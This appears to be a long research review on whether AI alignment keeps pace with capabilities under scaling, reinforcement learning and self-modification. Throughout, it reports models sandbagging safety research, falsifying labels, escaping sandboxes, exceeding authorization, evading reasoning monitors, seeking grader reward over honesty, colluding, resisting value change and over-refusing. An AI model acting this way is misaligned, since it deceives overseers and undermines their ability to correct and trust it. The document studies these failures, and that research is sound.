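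| Study | What the model learnt from | How far the effect carried |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stories about AIs that behave well or badly | Clear on similar questions, mostly absent elsewhere |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | Rewards for its own good conduct | Wide, but weak on scheming |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Explanations of Claude's principles, and stories | From text to an agent's actions |
| Li, Wichers and colleagues | Explanations, then examples of good conduct | From simple chats to an agent's actions |
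| Dubiński and colleagues | Examples of harmful conduct, mixed with good ones | Mainly where prompts resembled the harmful data |

Breadth of training data helps, but the amount of data and its range of subjects aren't enough to explain these results. OpenAI's 230,000 documents had little effect in situations very unlike the training, while conversations about health alone had a large effect. Experiments by Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the kind of example matters more. They first trained a model on about 30 million tokens of scenarios that closely resembled their test and showed an AI passing up a chance to do something unethical. The model's rate of misaligned actions fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

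Training on just 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice matched that result. These conversations were much less like the test, and the model trained on them also did better on a broader audit of its behavior. Training close to the test had mostly taught the model to pass the test. The quality of the advice also mattered, as the rate rose to 19% without a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit the constitution.

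A situation can be "out of distribution" in several ways. *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates this with a network that learns to recognize forks. If it has seen forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork is new but falls between familiar cases. A six-tined fork falls outside them in one respect, and a two-tined wooden fork seen from below does so in several. Developers can broaden the training in each respect, including ones that shouldn't matter. For example, when Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools to chat-based safety training, misaligned behavior in agents fell substantially, even though the tools were no use for the tasks.

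Varying the training data works best when developers know what to vary. In CoinRun, the agent trained on thousands of different level layouts but learned nothing about the coin, because the coin's position never varied. Anthropic made a similar mistake with Claude 4, whose safety training consisted almost entirely of chats even though people would also use it as an agent. Both mistakes are easy to see in hindsight. The fish recipes are a harder case, because few developers would think to check whether mentioning the sea makes a model dangerous.

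## Does alignment get better or worse as models are scaled up?

Researchers can also hold the tests fixed and change the model, comparing small models with large ones, early stages of training with late ones, or one generation with the next. Millidge's argument implies that intended values and skills will improve together. Soares expects skills to outpace values, though perhaps only past a threshold that no model has reached. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models withstand more optimization, but this doesn't show what happens to the models trained with them.

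### Do preferences become more consistent?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have anything like a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then showed 23 models pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They put each question in both orders and counted the answers over repeated samples. For each outcome they fitted an average utility μ and a variance σ², so that

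P(model prefers x to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x's average is one point higher than y's and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

The utility formula fitted to each model's choices predicted them better in more capable models. Preference loops, which a money pump exploits, appeared in fewer than 1% of sampled triples in the largest models, compared with the 25% that random choices would produce. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility under their own fitted formula more than 60% of the time.

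The models also valued some things as means to others. Larger models gave a situation suitably higher utility if it was more likely to lead to a good outcome. This pattern disappeared when the stated probabilities were unrealistic.

Shah pointed out that any behavior fits some utility function, but this result is harder to dismiss because a single number for each outcome accounts for many choices. Mazeika and colleagues could also estimate the utilities from a model's internal activity, and their estimates were more accurate for larger models.

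Part of the trend may come from the method. A small model that always answers "A" looks indifferent once its answers are averaged over both orders of the options, so some of the gain in consistency could come from larger models losing such habits. Requiring an answer also hides the difference between indifference and having no preference, which Thornley illustrates with the egg and the album. The models can also state a preference without giving anything up.

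Some of the preferences were ones that no developer would have chosen. GPT-4o valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and its choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The second figure comes from fitting a curve to the utility of saving N lives in each country:

U(N) = a · ln N + b.

If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is *e* raised to the power (difference in *b*)/*a*, so a modest difference in fitted utility can produce a very large ratio of lives. The model may also deny having such a preference when asked directly.

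Other values moved in different directions with scale. Larger models were more averse to gaining power by force, while their liking for other kinds of power stayed moderate. They were also less willing to have their values changed. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by describing futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and checking whether the model disliked the reversal more when its original preference was stronger. This correlation was stronger in larger models, but random answers weaken any correlation, so some of the difference could come from larger models answering more consistently. Mazeika and colleagues say the result doesn't show that current models actively resist correction.

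These results support Millidge's expectation that something like a utility function would develop along with a model's other abilities. They also count against the idea that an AI's goal is a free parameter, since more capable models had more similar utilities, even across model families. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the cause is overlapping training text. But if shared text determines much of what models value, developers have less control over those values, and a model can rank outcomes very consistently in an order that nobody wanted.

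### A wrong goal or a hot mess?

Millidge expects an AI with a badly broken utility function to act incoherently rather than pursue an alien goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is of each kind. An archer whose arrows all land a foot to the left has a bias, while one whose arrows land all around the target has a high variance. In the same way,

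error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error.

An error-incoherence of 0 means a model fails the same way every time, and 1 means its failures have nothing in common. Hägele and colleagues ran most questions at least 30 times on each model. The questions covered science, general knowledge, software repair and AI safety.

The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Harder questions take longer, but that doesn't fully explain the pattern. When Hägele and colleagues divided the attempts at each question into longer and shorter ones, the longer ones were much less consistent but about as accurate.

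In the Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion weights, larger models failed more consistently on easy questions and less consistently on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. A larger model can fail less consistently even if its random error shrinks, because error-incoherence measures variance as a share of total error. For example, if a small model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, while a large one has 1 of each, the variance halves but error-incoherence rises from 20% to 50%.

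Another experiment bears more directly on the dispute about goals. Hägele and colleagues trained networks of several sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. They wanted to know whether a model learns the right objective before or after it learns to pursue an objective well. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so they learnt the right objective sooner than they learnt to pursue it reliably.

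That result favors Millidge's later claim that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. But every training example led to the correct lowest point, whereas human raters may reward flattery. Hägele and colleagues, who acknowledge this problem, divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what people intended. They worry that if the objective is badly specified, the second part would account for most of the remaining error as models became more capable. A more capable model would then have fewer accidental failures and more that come from doing exactly what its training rewarded.

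Most of the tests were also questions with known answers, and a wrong answer about chemistry isn't evidence of a wrong goal. For open-ended safety questions, the researchers measured how much the text of the answers varied, but two quite different answers can serve the same goal.

*Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* seem to disagree about whether larger models are more coherent because they measure different things. Mazeika and colleagues asked whether a model's one-letter choices are consistent with each other across many questions. Hägele and colleagues asked whether a model does the same thing each time it attempts one question, often after long reasoning. A model could have stable preferences and still act on them unreliably over a long task. Its errors would then give people some protection from a bad utility function, but that protection would shrink as models got better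 at long tasks. Averaging several attempts already reduces variance in proportion to their number, though an agent can't average actions it can't undo.

### Learning to please the grader

Besides making models larger, developers have greatly scaled up reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's work. A model whose goal is to do what its users intend and one whose goal is a high grade behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to distinguish them by changing what a model believes about its grader.

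Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on invented news articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain style of code and users preferred the opposite. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. If the copies then write code differently, each favoring the style its supposed grader prefers, the model is to that extent seeking reward. The documents described users' preferences as well as the grader's because a model that read only about the grader's might assume users shared them, and follow them to be helpful. The researchers kept this information out of the prompt because a capable model might recognize it as a test.

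If R is the rate at which a copy uses a given style, the measure is

gap = logit R(grader for, users against) − logit R(grader against, users for),

where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model sides with its grader. When the researchers tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or company leaders, it identified the right party on a set of short programming tasks.

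They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests. Little changed in comparisons that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and company leaders.

In the most worrying test, a model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The early version broke it 40% of the time if its documents said the grader rewarded task completion, and 24% if they said the grader rewarded honesty. The late version broke it 87% of the time in the first case and 9% in the second. Believing that the grader rewarded task completion rather than honesty roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in the run, and multiplied them by nearly 70 later on.

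On these tests, more reinforcement learning made alignment worse. The late version's honesty depended on whether it thought honesty would score well. It had learned the wrong goal and that goal generalized well, which is the failure the critics predict. A more capable model can also please its grader more skilfully because it understands the grader better. But the goal of pleasing a grader doesn't clearly specify what the model should do when no grader is present.

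The strength of the trend varied between tests, and a released model would also have had safety training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and didn't find the effect. This suggests that reward-seeking depends on the details of training, though one failed replication on a different model can't refute the o3 result.

Signs of the same tendency have appeared outside OpenAI. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that its Fable 5 model reasoned more about graders as training went on, without always putting this into words. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader, its behavior changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was helping it earn reward.

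### Why some traits spread

The framework for training pressures from Apollo Research, called Trait Selection Decomposition, is meant to explain such trends. The basic mechanism is easiest to see in a replicator equation, borrowed from population genetics. Let p be the share of a model's attempts that show some trait, and let r₁ and r₀ be the average rewards of attempts with and without it. In a simple version,

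change in p per training step = c · p(1 − p) · (r₁ − r₀),

where c reflects how fast the model learns. A trait that never appears can't spread, because p is 0 and there is nothing to reinforce. Otherwise the trait's log-odds rise by c(r₁ − r₀) at every step. If that is 0.01, a trait that starts in 1% of attempts reaches 50% after about 460 steps and 99% after about 920.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives some evidence that equations like this work in practice. The researchers fitted the learning constant on a single training run, then used measurements taken before reinforcement learning began to predict how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. The same approach predicted whether a bad habit would grow or shrink under different reward functions. The habits it helped suppress were mild, such as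 unnecessary formatting. Scheming might be too rare at the start of training for anyone to measure its share.

Apollo Research's framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose a model can do each kind of task either from a habit suited to that task or by working out what the grader will reward, and that it uses the habit 1,000 times as often at first. Each training step multiplies the weight of the habit by e^0.02 for the task in that step only, and the weight of reasoning about the grader by e^0.01 for every task.

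| Training | Growth of each habit | Growth of grader-reasoning | Which the model uses more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 steps on one task | e²⁴ | e¹² | The habit, overwhelmingly |
| 1,200 steps spread over 12 tasks | e² | e¹² | Grader-reasoning, by about 22 to 1 |

The general strategy wins in the second case even though it learns half as fast, because it benefits from every training step. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with its own toy model. Reward-seeking can start out rarer and still take over if training has enough extra variety.

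Other things transfer besides reward-seeking, though. A comment on *Physics of RL* gives the example of arithmetic, which is useful in many environments and has nothing to do with pleasing a grader. A sincere wish to do what users want would transfer too. If it earned as much reward as reward-seeking, r₁ − r₀ would be 0 and reinforcement learning would have no systematic tendency to replace one with the other. The motives a model had beforehand would then matter a great deal, as Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* also points out.

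The two motives earn different rewards wherever the grader makes mistakes. If sincerity earns even slightly less reward on average, the replicator equation implies that it will shrink throughout training. Halving the difference in reward only doubles the number of steps this takes. Developers who use more reinforcement learning therefore need more accurate graders just to keep the same values.

### From one generation to the next

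On many tests the newest models misbehave much less than their predecessors, though one might expect the opposite if reinforcement learning encourages reward-seeking. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was authorized to do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that Sol falsified data labels in 36% of runs and Astra in 0.17%.

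Google's Gemini 4 Argon also misbehaved significantly less than its predecessors in Apollo Research's tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, much less often than Mythos 5 did.

One kind of misconduct got worse from Sol to Astra. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra did worse work when a task was presented as safety research, without saying so. Sol had shown almost no gap. Within a single generation, then, OpenAI's models became much less likely to exceed their authority but more likely to hold back effort in secret. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that models of Astra's class could evade monitoring of their written reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed them to, although Astra was less likely than Sol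 to violate safety restrictions overall.

The longer record has no steady trend either. In early 2025, Apollo Research found that o3 and o4-mini schemed less than the older o1. A month later, Apollo found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 deceived people strategically more than any other frontier model it had studied. Højmark and colleagues note that, in METR's tests, Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model tested in the same setup.

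These comparisons are weak evidence about scaling itself, because each new generation also differs from the last in its data, safety training and tools. Developers also know which tests the last model failed. OpenAI designed its authorization test after a real incident, so a perfect score may reflect a targeted fix. Such fixes are useful, but they don't show that models behave better as they become more capable.

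### When a model suspects a test

In 41–51% of Apollo Research's samples, Astra voiced suspicion that it was being tested. Apollo Research had only three days for its tests and concluded that Astra's low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. When asked whether it was in an evaluation, Gemini 4 Argon wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought".

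A little arithmetic shows how much suspicion could hide. If a model suspects a test in a share s of its runs, then

measured rate = s · (rate when suspicious) + (1 − s) · (rate when not suspicious).

Suppose Astra suspected a test in 51% of the label runs and never falsified anything in those. Its measured falsification rate of 0.17% would then mean a rate of 0.35% in the remaining runs, still about a hundredth of Sol's. For Astra to falsify as often as Sol when it doesn't suspect a test, it would have to suspect one in about 99.5% of runs and mention this in only about half of them.

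Transformer points out that Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than its predecessors did, so it may suspect tests more often than it says. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs of unspoken grader awareness inside Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes where the prompt didn't mention grading. Voiced suspicion alone is therefore too weak to explain the whole fall in Astra's misconduct, and nobody has reliably counted the unvoiced kind. Even the runs without suspicion show how Astra would behave in real work only if the test resembles that work.

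A model's suspicion that it is being tested can make results look worse as well as better. A model that thinks a scenario is a game may break a rule that it would follow if it thought a real person could be hurt. A reward-seeking model may misbehave because it thinks the grader wants it to, as the late version of o3 did when it broke its promises. Suspicion can also distort tests of reward-seeking itself. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that chose the users' preference over the grader's because it expected graders to reward that choice.

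A reward-seeker should do better on alignment tests as it becomes more capable, because it gets better at recognizing what the tests reward. Misconduct would therefore fall if models were becoming better aligned, but also if they were becoming better at pleasing graders. Changing a model's beliefs through training, as Højmark and colleagues did, can help separate the two explanations, whereas counting bad actions in a test the model recognizes can't.

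### Is there a common scale?

None of these studies compares the growth of capability and alignment on a common scale. Mazeika and colleagues compared the consistency of a model's preferences with its score on a general knowledge test, but a point on one measure isn't equivalent to a point on the other. For the same reason, it's unclear whether Astra's improvement from 48% to 0% on OpenAI's test is larger or smaller than its improvement at science.

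The experiment with the bowl-shaped function comes closest, because it used the same units to measure how far a network missed the right objective and how erratically the network pursued it. But it tested only an objective that people could write down exactly.

A more useful test would record whether a model is competent and whether it behaves as intended in each of a wide range of situations. Langosco and colleagues did something like this in CoinRun, where an agent could fail by dying or by running past the coin. Repeating such a test with models of different sizes would show whether larger models are skilled but misaligned in more or fewer situations.

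The answer could depend on whether one counts misbehavior as a share of the kinds of task a model is competent at or as a total. Suppose a small model is competent at 100 of 1,000 kinds of task and misbehaves in five of those, while a larger model is competent at 600 and misbehaves in 12. The larger model's rate of misbehavior is lower, at 2% rather than 5%, but it can do competent harm in more than twice as many kinds of task.

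## What happens to alignment in systems that already modify themselves?

Developers usually decide what changes from one model to the next, but some AI agents now make some changes themselves by saving lessons from past tasks, writing their own tools or training on problems they have invented. In most studies of such agents, the policy (h in the notation of Pu and colleagues) changes while the procedure for changing it stays fixed. This falls well short of full recursive self-improvement, but these studies can show what happens to an agent's conduct when nobody checks each change.

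### Agents that refused less

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested several kinds of self-modifying agent before and after they changed. Some of the models had retrained their own weights with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems, tries to solve them and learns from whether running the code confirms its answers. Every model that trained on data it had generated scored lower on safety tests afterwards. The researchers also ran the method for 200 steps on models with 7 billion weights, tested them every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually. The decline occurred even when the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

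An agent can also become less cautious without any change to its weights. One coding agent, built on a 480-billion-parameter model, worked on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. With these notes in its prompt, its refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 25% of cases, it neither refused nor fully complied.

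Another test used an automated search to look for a better way to organize an agent's work on ordinary programming problems. After 20 rounds, the best arrangement had the agent write three answers independently and select from them. The agent's refusal rate on malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Shao and colleagues found that the selection step favored more detailed answers, which could also be more harmful.

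The model itself may have been just as ready to refuse as before. If each answer is a refusal 36.3% of the time, and the selection step picks a refusal only when all three answers are refusals, then

refusal rate = 0.363³ ≈ 4.8%,

which is close to the measured rate. The real attempts were probably not fully independent, but the calculation shows how a harmless-looking change to a system can undo a safeguard without changing the model's dispositions.

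Simple remedies helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its notes as reference material raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original score. Shao and colleagues suspect that the original safety training was shallow and easily lost. But some of the self-trained models were base models, which normally haven't had the later training that teaches refusal, so their scores are weak evidence about how long deliberate safety training lasts.

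### What past success teaches

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from its memory about what people want. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each one, a model received a record of past actions and the feedback on them, then handled a new request. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the record in more than 60% of cases, even though this harmed the user or the business. In one case, a user had been shot, and the medical assistant offered only reassurance and advice to breathe deeply. Without the memory, none of the models behaved unsafely in these cases.

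Because the researchers wrote the records themselves, the 60% figure measures how easily such a record can mislead a model, not how often this happens in practice. In a slightly more natural test, a simulated run of 100 customer-service conversations, the agent behaved steadily until about the 60th conversation, then abruptly got worse. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

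Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, studied how such experience can override earlier training. They trained models toward a desired behavior, then let a record of actions and rewards build up in each model's prompt while its weights stayed fixed. In one experiment, a model could solve a mathematics problem directly, losing 0.2 points, or use a coding tool, losing 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Two versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B, had first learnt to use the tool appropriately, one from pairs of better and worse answers and the other from rewards. They then worked through easy problems before hard ones.

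| Model | Tool use on hard problems, before and after five rounds | Accuracy on hard problems, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B without the extra training | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Trained on pairs of answers | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Trained with rewards | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |

Both trained versions started out more accurate than the original model and ended up less accurate. Using the tool deducts an extra 0.5 points, so it is worth using on a hard problem if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 0.5/5, or 10 percentage points. On an easy problem, it would have to raise the chance by 42 percentage points. An agent that has seen only easy problems therefore has good reason to stop using the tool, and its mistake is to keep avoiding it on hard ones. It would be misleading to call this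 selfishness. It also isn't a case of capabilities outrunning alignment, because the agent's ability fell along with its trained behavior.

In a second experiment, eight agents each chose whether to collude. If enough of them did, the colluders' capital grew by 20%. If too few did, the colluders lost 20%, and agents that stayed out kept what they had. When success required four colluders, 76.8% of untrained agents colluded at first. Training against collusion cut this to 57.1% or 35.7%, depending on the method. Over three rounds, experience weakened the effect of this training when only two or four colluders were needed, and collusion rose. When six or eight were needed, early attempts failed, which reinforced the training, and collusion fell, often almost to zero.

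Earlier training also held up in a third experiment, in which agents bargained over a number that some had to push up and others down. Over six rounds, a model trained to keep to its assigned role continued to do so, while models without that training increasingly broke theirs. Han and colleagues conclude that alignment erodes rapidly under self-evolution, but their results support only the narrower claim that it can erode quickly when the environment rewards violations.

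### Separating self-modification from chance

Language-model agents behave differently each time they run, so an agent that misbehaves after changing itself might have done so anyway. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) therefore ran agents in pairs in *SEABENCH*. Each agent worked as a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records, but only one could revise its standing instructions, memory handling or tools as it worked. The researchers then switched off self-modification and gave both agents new tasks that each had a safe solution.

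The self-modifying agents completed 47.2% of the new tasks, compared with 35.7% for the others. They also failed on safety more often. Some learnt to combine every available record for one task and then did the same where the information should have stayed private. One wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only when asked to. Agents that changed their tools failed most often, in 55.8% of tests, compared with 38.8% for those that changed their instructions and 37.1% for those that changed their memory.

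In the main comparison, the self-modifying agents had 316 safety failures in 720 tests, and the agents paired with them had none. But the paired agents had none because of how Das and colleagues chose the tests. They used an automated search that rewrote tasks to find ones where the self-modifying agent failed and its partner stayed safe, much as a security team looks for weaknesses. The results show that such failures exist, but not how common they are.

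A fairer comparison includes every version of a task that the search tried:

| Outcome in 3,435 paired attempts | Number |
|---|---|
| Both agents failed on safety | 591 |
| Only the self-modifying agent failed | 514 |
| Only the unmodified agent failed | 242 |
| Neither failed | 2,088 |

The self-modifying agents failed 32% of the time and the unmodified agents 24%. In 242 cases only the unmodified agent failed, so a single before-and-after comparison can mislead. Self-modification still seems to have caused harm, because cases in which only the self-modifying agent failed were more than twice as common. But the search was steering toward those cases, so the difference could be smaller in ordinary use.

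A rise in harmful actions can also come from greater skill. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes agents that refined written instructions for reusable skills, keeping the revisions that helped on harmless tasks. Over 100 steps, their performance on such tasks rose by an average of 9.6 percentage points, but they also carried out more harmful requests. Better instructions may simply have made them better at whatever they attempted. In general,

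rate of harm = share of harmful requests attempted × success rate on those attempts.

If an agent attempts 40% of harmful requests and its success rate rises from 50% to 75%, the rate of harm rises from 20% to 30% even though the agent is no more willing to cause harm. Alignment would still have failed to keep up with capabilities, because the agent has become competent in situations where it was never well behaved. But greater skill would have exposed an old flaw, which developers could have found by checking what the agent attempted instead of what it achieved.

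### Flaws that successors inherit

An agent that saves successful methods can also save their flaws. According to *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026), this starts when an agent completes a task unsafely and saves the method as a skill for later use.

Pu and colleagues recount an experiment by Roesner and Kohno that followed such a flaw across generations. The experiment used Hyperagents, a system that can rewrite both the agent that does the tasks and the part that makes the improvements. Misleading benchmark tasks led the system to write a standing instruction that switched off a security check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code even on ordinary tasks. The instruction survived further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark and disappeared only when the system evolved on a benchmark that explicitly penalized the insecure behavior.

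Cleaning up the tasks wasn't enough because the clean tasks gave the system no reason to remove the instruction. In the replicator equation, a trait that makes no difference to reward tends neither to spread nor to shrink. Suppose each update has a chance x of adding a hidden flaw and a chance y of removing any given flaw that is already there. The average number of flaws, n, then follows

nₜ₊₁ = (1 − y) · nₜ + x.

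If each update has a 2% chance of adding a flaw, and no test penalizes flaws so none are removed, a system that starts with none has an average of four after 200 updates. If tests give each flaw a 10% chance of being caught and removed per update, the average never rises above 0.2.

The experiment also partly tests the claim that a self-improving AI will repair its skills but not its values. The system left a flaw in place for generations, but the flaw was in a skill, writing secure code, and the system dropped the bad instruction once its score depended on doing so. The repair depended on whether the benchmark measured the flaw, so the result supports the claim only to the extent that flaws in values are harder to measure than flaws in skills. Pu and colleagues add that the documented change was to the instructions for doing tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that the improvement procedure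 itself became corrupted.

### A gauge for drift

One proposed safeguard is to measure how far a system has moved at each step and stop it if it goes too far. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, built a Goal Drift Index from four kinds of change in a model's output. They used human judgements of drift to set the weights:

drift = 0.38 · meaning + 0.29 · statistical patterns + 0.21 · structure + 0.12 · vocabulary.

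They tested it on Qwen3-8B, which repeatedly revised its work on each of 189 tasks, for up to 20 cycles. The system stops if drift passes a threshold of 0.44, if a cycle satisfies none of its constraints (such as writing valid code and not making up facts), if it looks too likely to lose earlier gains, or if quality has barely changed for three cycles.

| Kind of task | Quality before and after | Average drift | Constraint violations |
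|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 → 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 → 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 → 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Truthfulness improved least and drifted most, and more than half of its violations were fabrications. Sahoo and colleagues note that code either passes or fails, whereas truthfulness improves more gradually. This fits the critics' view that self-improvement works best where feedback is clear, though answering factual questions truthfully takes knowledge as well as honesty.

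The index measures change, which isn't the same as misalignment. If a model replaces a false answer with a true one, the meaning changes a great deal and the index rises, even though the model has become more truthful. A single word can turn a warning into encouragement while leaving the structure and vocabulary almost the same. If the system's values were wrong at the start, a low score means they are still wrong.

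The experiment is also a mild test, since the cycles ran separately on each task, which is more like redrafting an answer than redesigning a system. Proving that the safeguards kept drift low would require matching runs without them. The paper also gives two incompatible figures, 27.5% and 91.5%, for the share of tasks that settled before the 20-cycle limit. Its simplest idea, tracking quality and constraints together in every cycle, is probably its most useful.

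### Neglect or unequal generalization?

In these studies, agents became more capable while their conduct got worse. This is weaker evidence against Millidge than it seems, because in most of the studies the improvement process rewarded only task success. Absolute Zero rewards a model for inventing useful problems and solving them correctly. The workflow search used programming scores. The agents in SEABench received feedback on whether they had completed a task, but never on whether they had done so safely.

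Millidge's argument requires the utility function to keep learning as the rest of the system grows. In these experiments, the agents kept getting new feedback on their skills but none on their values. Their loss of alignment therefore doesn't show that values are harder to learn than skills.

Self-modifying systems were safer when researchers included safety in the process. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents accumulated experience while their weights stayed fixed. Memories of completing harmless tasks made the agents less safe, while memories of refusing harmful requests made them safer, though they then refused too many legitimate requests. A safeguard in *Practice Makes Unsafe* stopped unsafe skills from spreading, and one version left the agents almost as useful as agents that evolved without the safeguard. Pu and colleagues describe SIGMA, a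 method in which a model writes its own training tasks and scoring guides from a specification of the intended behavior. After one round, the model was safer in tests and had kept its general abilities.

These are small successes, and letting the evaluator evolve can cause problems. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent's skills and the program that evaluated them improved together. When the researchers removed the evaluator's fixed reference points, one of its measures began to pass almost every report, even as a separate skill score improved. In another study, a model's reviews of code became more favorable while the code got worse. So a learned evaluator that develops along with the system may still stop reflecting what people want unless something outside the system corrects it.

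Critics could also reply that they expect this neglect. Task success is easier to score than good conduct, so a system that improves itself will tend to get plenty of feedback on its skills and little on its values. That is a good reason to worry about how developers will build these systems, but it isn't evidence that values generalize worse than skills when both get good feedback.

Refusal is also a narrow measure of alignment. An agent with dangerous aims of its own could still refuse to write malware for a stranger, and a well-meaning agent could fail to recognize a harmful request. The refund and personal-assistant experiments come closer to what worries Yudkowsky and Soares, because the agents misbehaved on tasks that nobody meant to be harmful, though the failures look more like bad habits than the pursuit of a lasting goal.

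Most of the runs were short, from three rounds to 200 steps, and many used models far weaker than today's best. Few let the system revise its own improvement procedure. Problems that build up slowly might not have appeared yet, but larger models with better safety training might stay cautious for longer. Size alone doesn't seem to protect a model, since the coding agent with 480 billion weights lost much of its caution in three rounds.

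### The comparison that would test the argument

Few studies collect the evidence needed to tell whether alignment survives self-modification. Pu and colleagues examined six systems that reuse a revised improvement procedure, including Hyperagents, and found much better evidence about their capabilities than about whether constraints and human control remained effective across successors. They also cite a review of 114 studies, 26 of which claimed to improve an improvement procedure. Only four of these compared the old and new procedures from identical starting points with the same resources.

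Pu and colleagues recommend starting two copies of a system from the same state and giving one the old improvement procedure and the other the revised one. Both copies would have the same tasks, permissions and budgets, and outside tests would track their successors. A line of successors would pass only if every version met every requirement, so a system that leaked private data in its third generation would fail even if its first and last versions behaved well.

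To test Millidge's argument, the copies would have to differ in how their values learn. Both would improve their skills in the same way. The first would keep a frozen reward model, while the second would retrain a reward model of the same kind as its main network in every generation, using fresh human judgements about the new situations it had reached. A third copy that never changed would show how much results vary by chance. In each generation, researchers would test the copies in situations less and less like the original training and record

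gap = share of situations in which the system is competent but misbehaves.

If the gap rose from 5% to 20% in the first copy but only to 7% in the second, failing to retrain the reward model would explain most of the increase, as Millidge would expect. If the gap rose to 20% in both, retraining would not have helped, and the critics' case would be much stronger. If it stayed at 5% in both, even frozen values would have kept up with capabilities over that range.

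The fresh judgements would need care, because critics expect them to fail once an AI knows more than its raters. Researchers could test this by choosing problems whose consequences they know, then collecting the judgements from people who don't know them. They could then see whether the second copy learnt to do what was good or only what looked good to its raters.

The final tests would also need a judge that took no part in the training. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) lists safety evaluation under a changing judge as an unsolved problem. A fixed judge would make the generations comparable, but a capable enough successor could do things that the judge couldn't understand. The experiment would therefore be most reliable for abilities that people can still check, while the dispute is mainly about abilities they can't.

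## Would a self-improving AI preserve its values in its successors?

The coding agents that lost their caution had no reason to protect it, because no part of them compared the next version's behavior with their own. A more capable AI might make that comparison deliberately. If it has goals and can foresee what a successor would do, it may refuse to build one that has different goals.

### Why an agent would keep its goals

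Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems will share certain tendencies unless their designers counteract them. One is a tendency to preserve their goals. An agent that wants to win chess games will win more of them if its future self wants the same thing, so changing its goal would be a mistake when judged by its current goal.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this argument holds. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates how a modification would change its later behavior and judges the resulting future by its current utility function.

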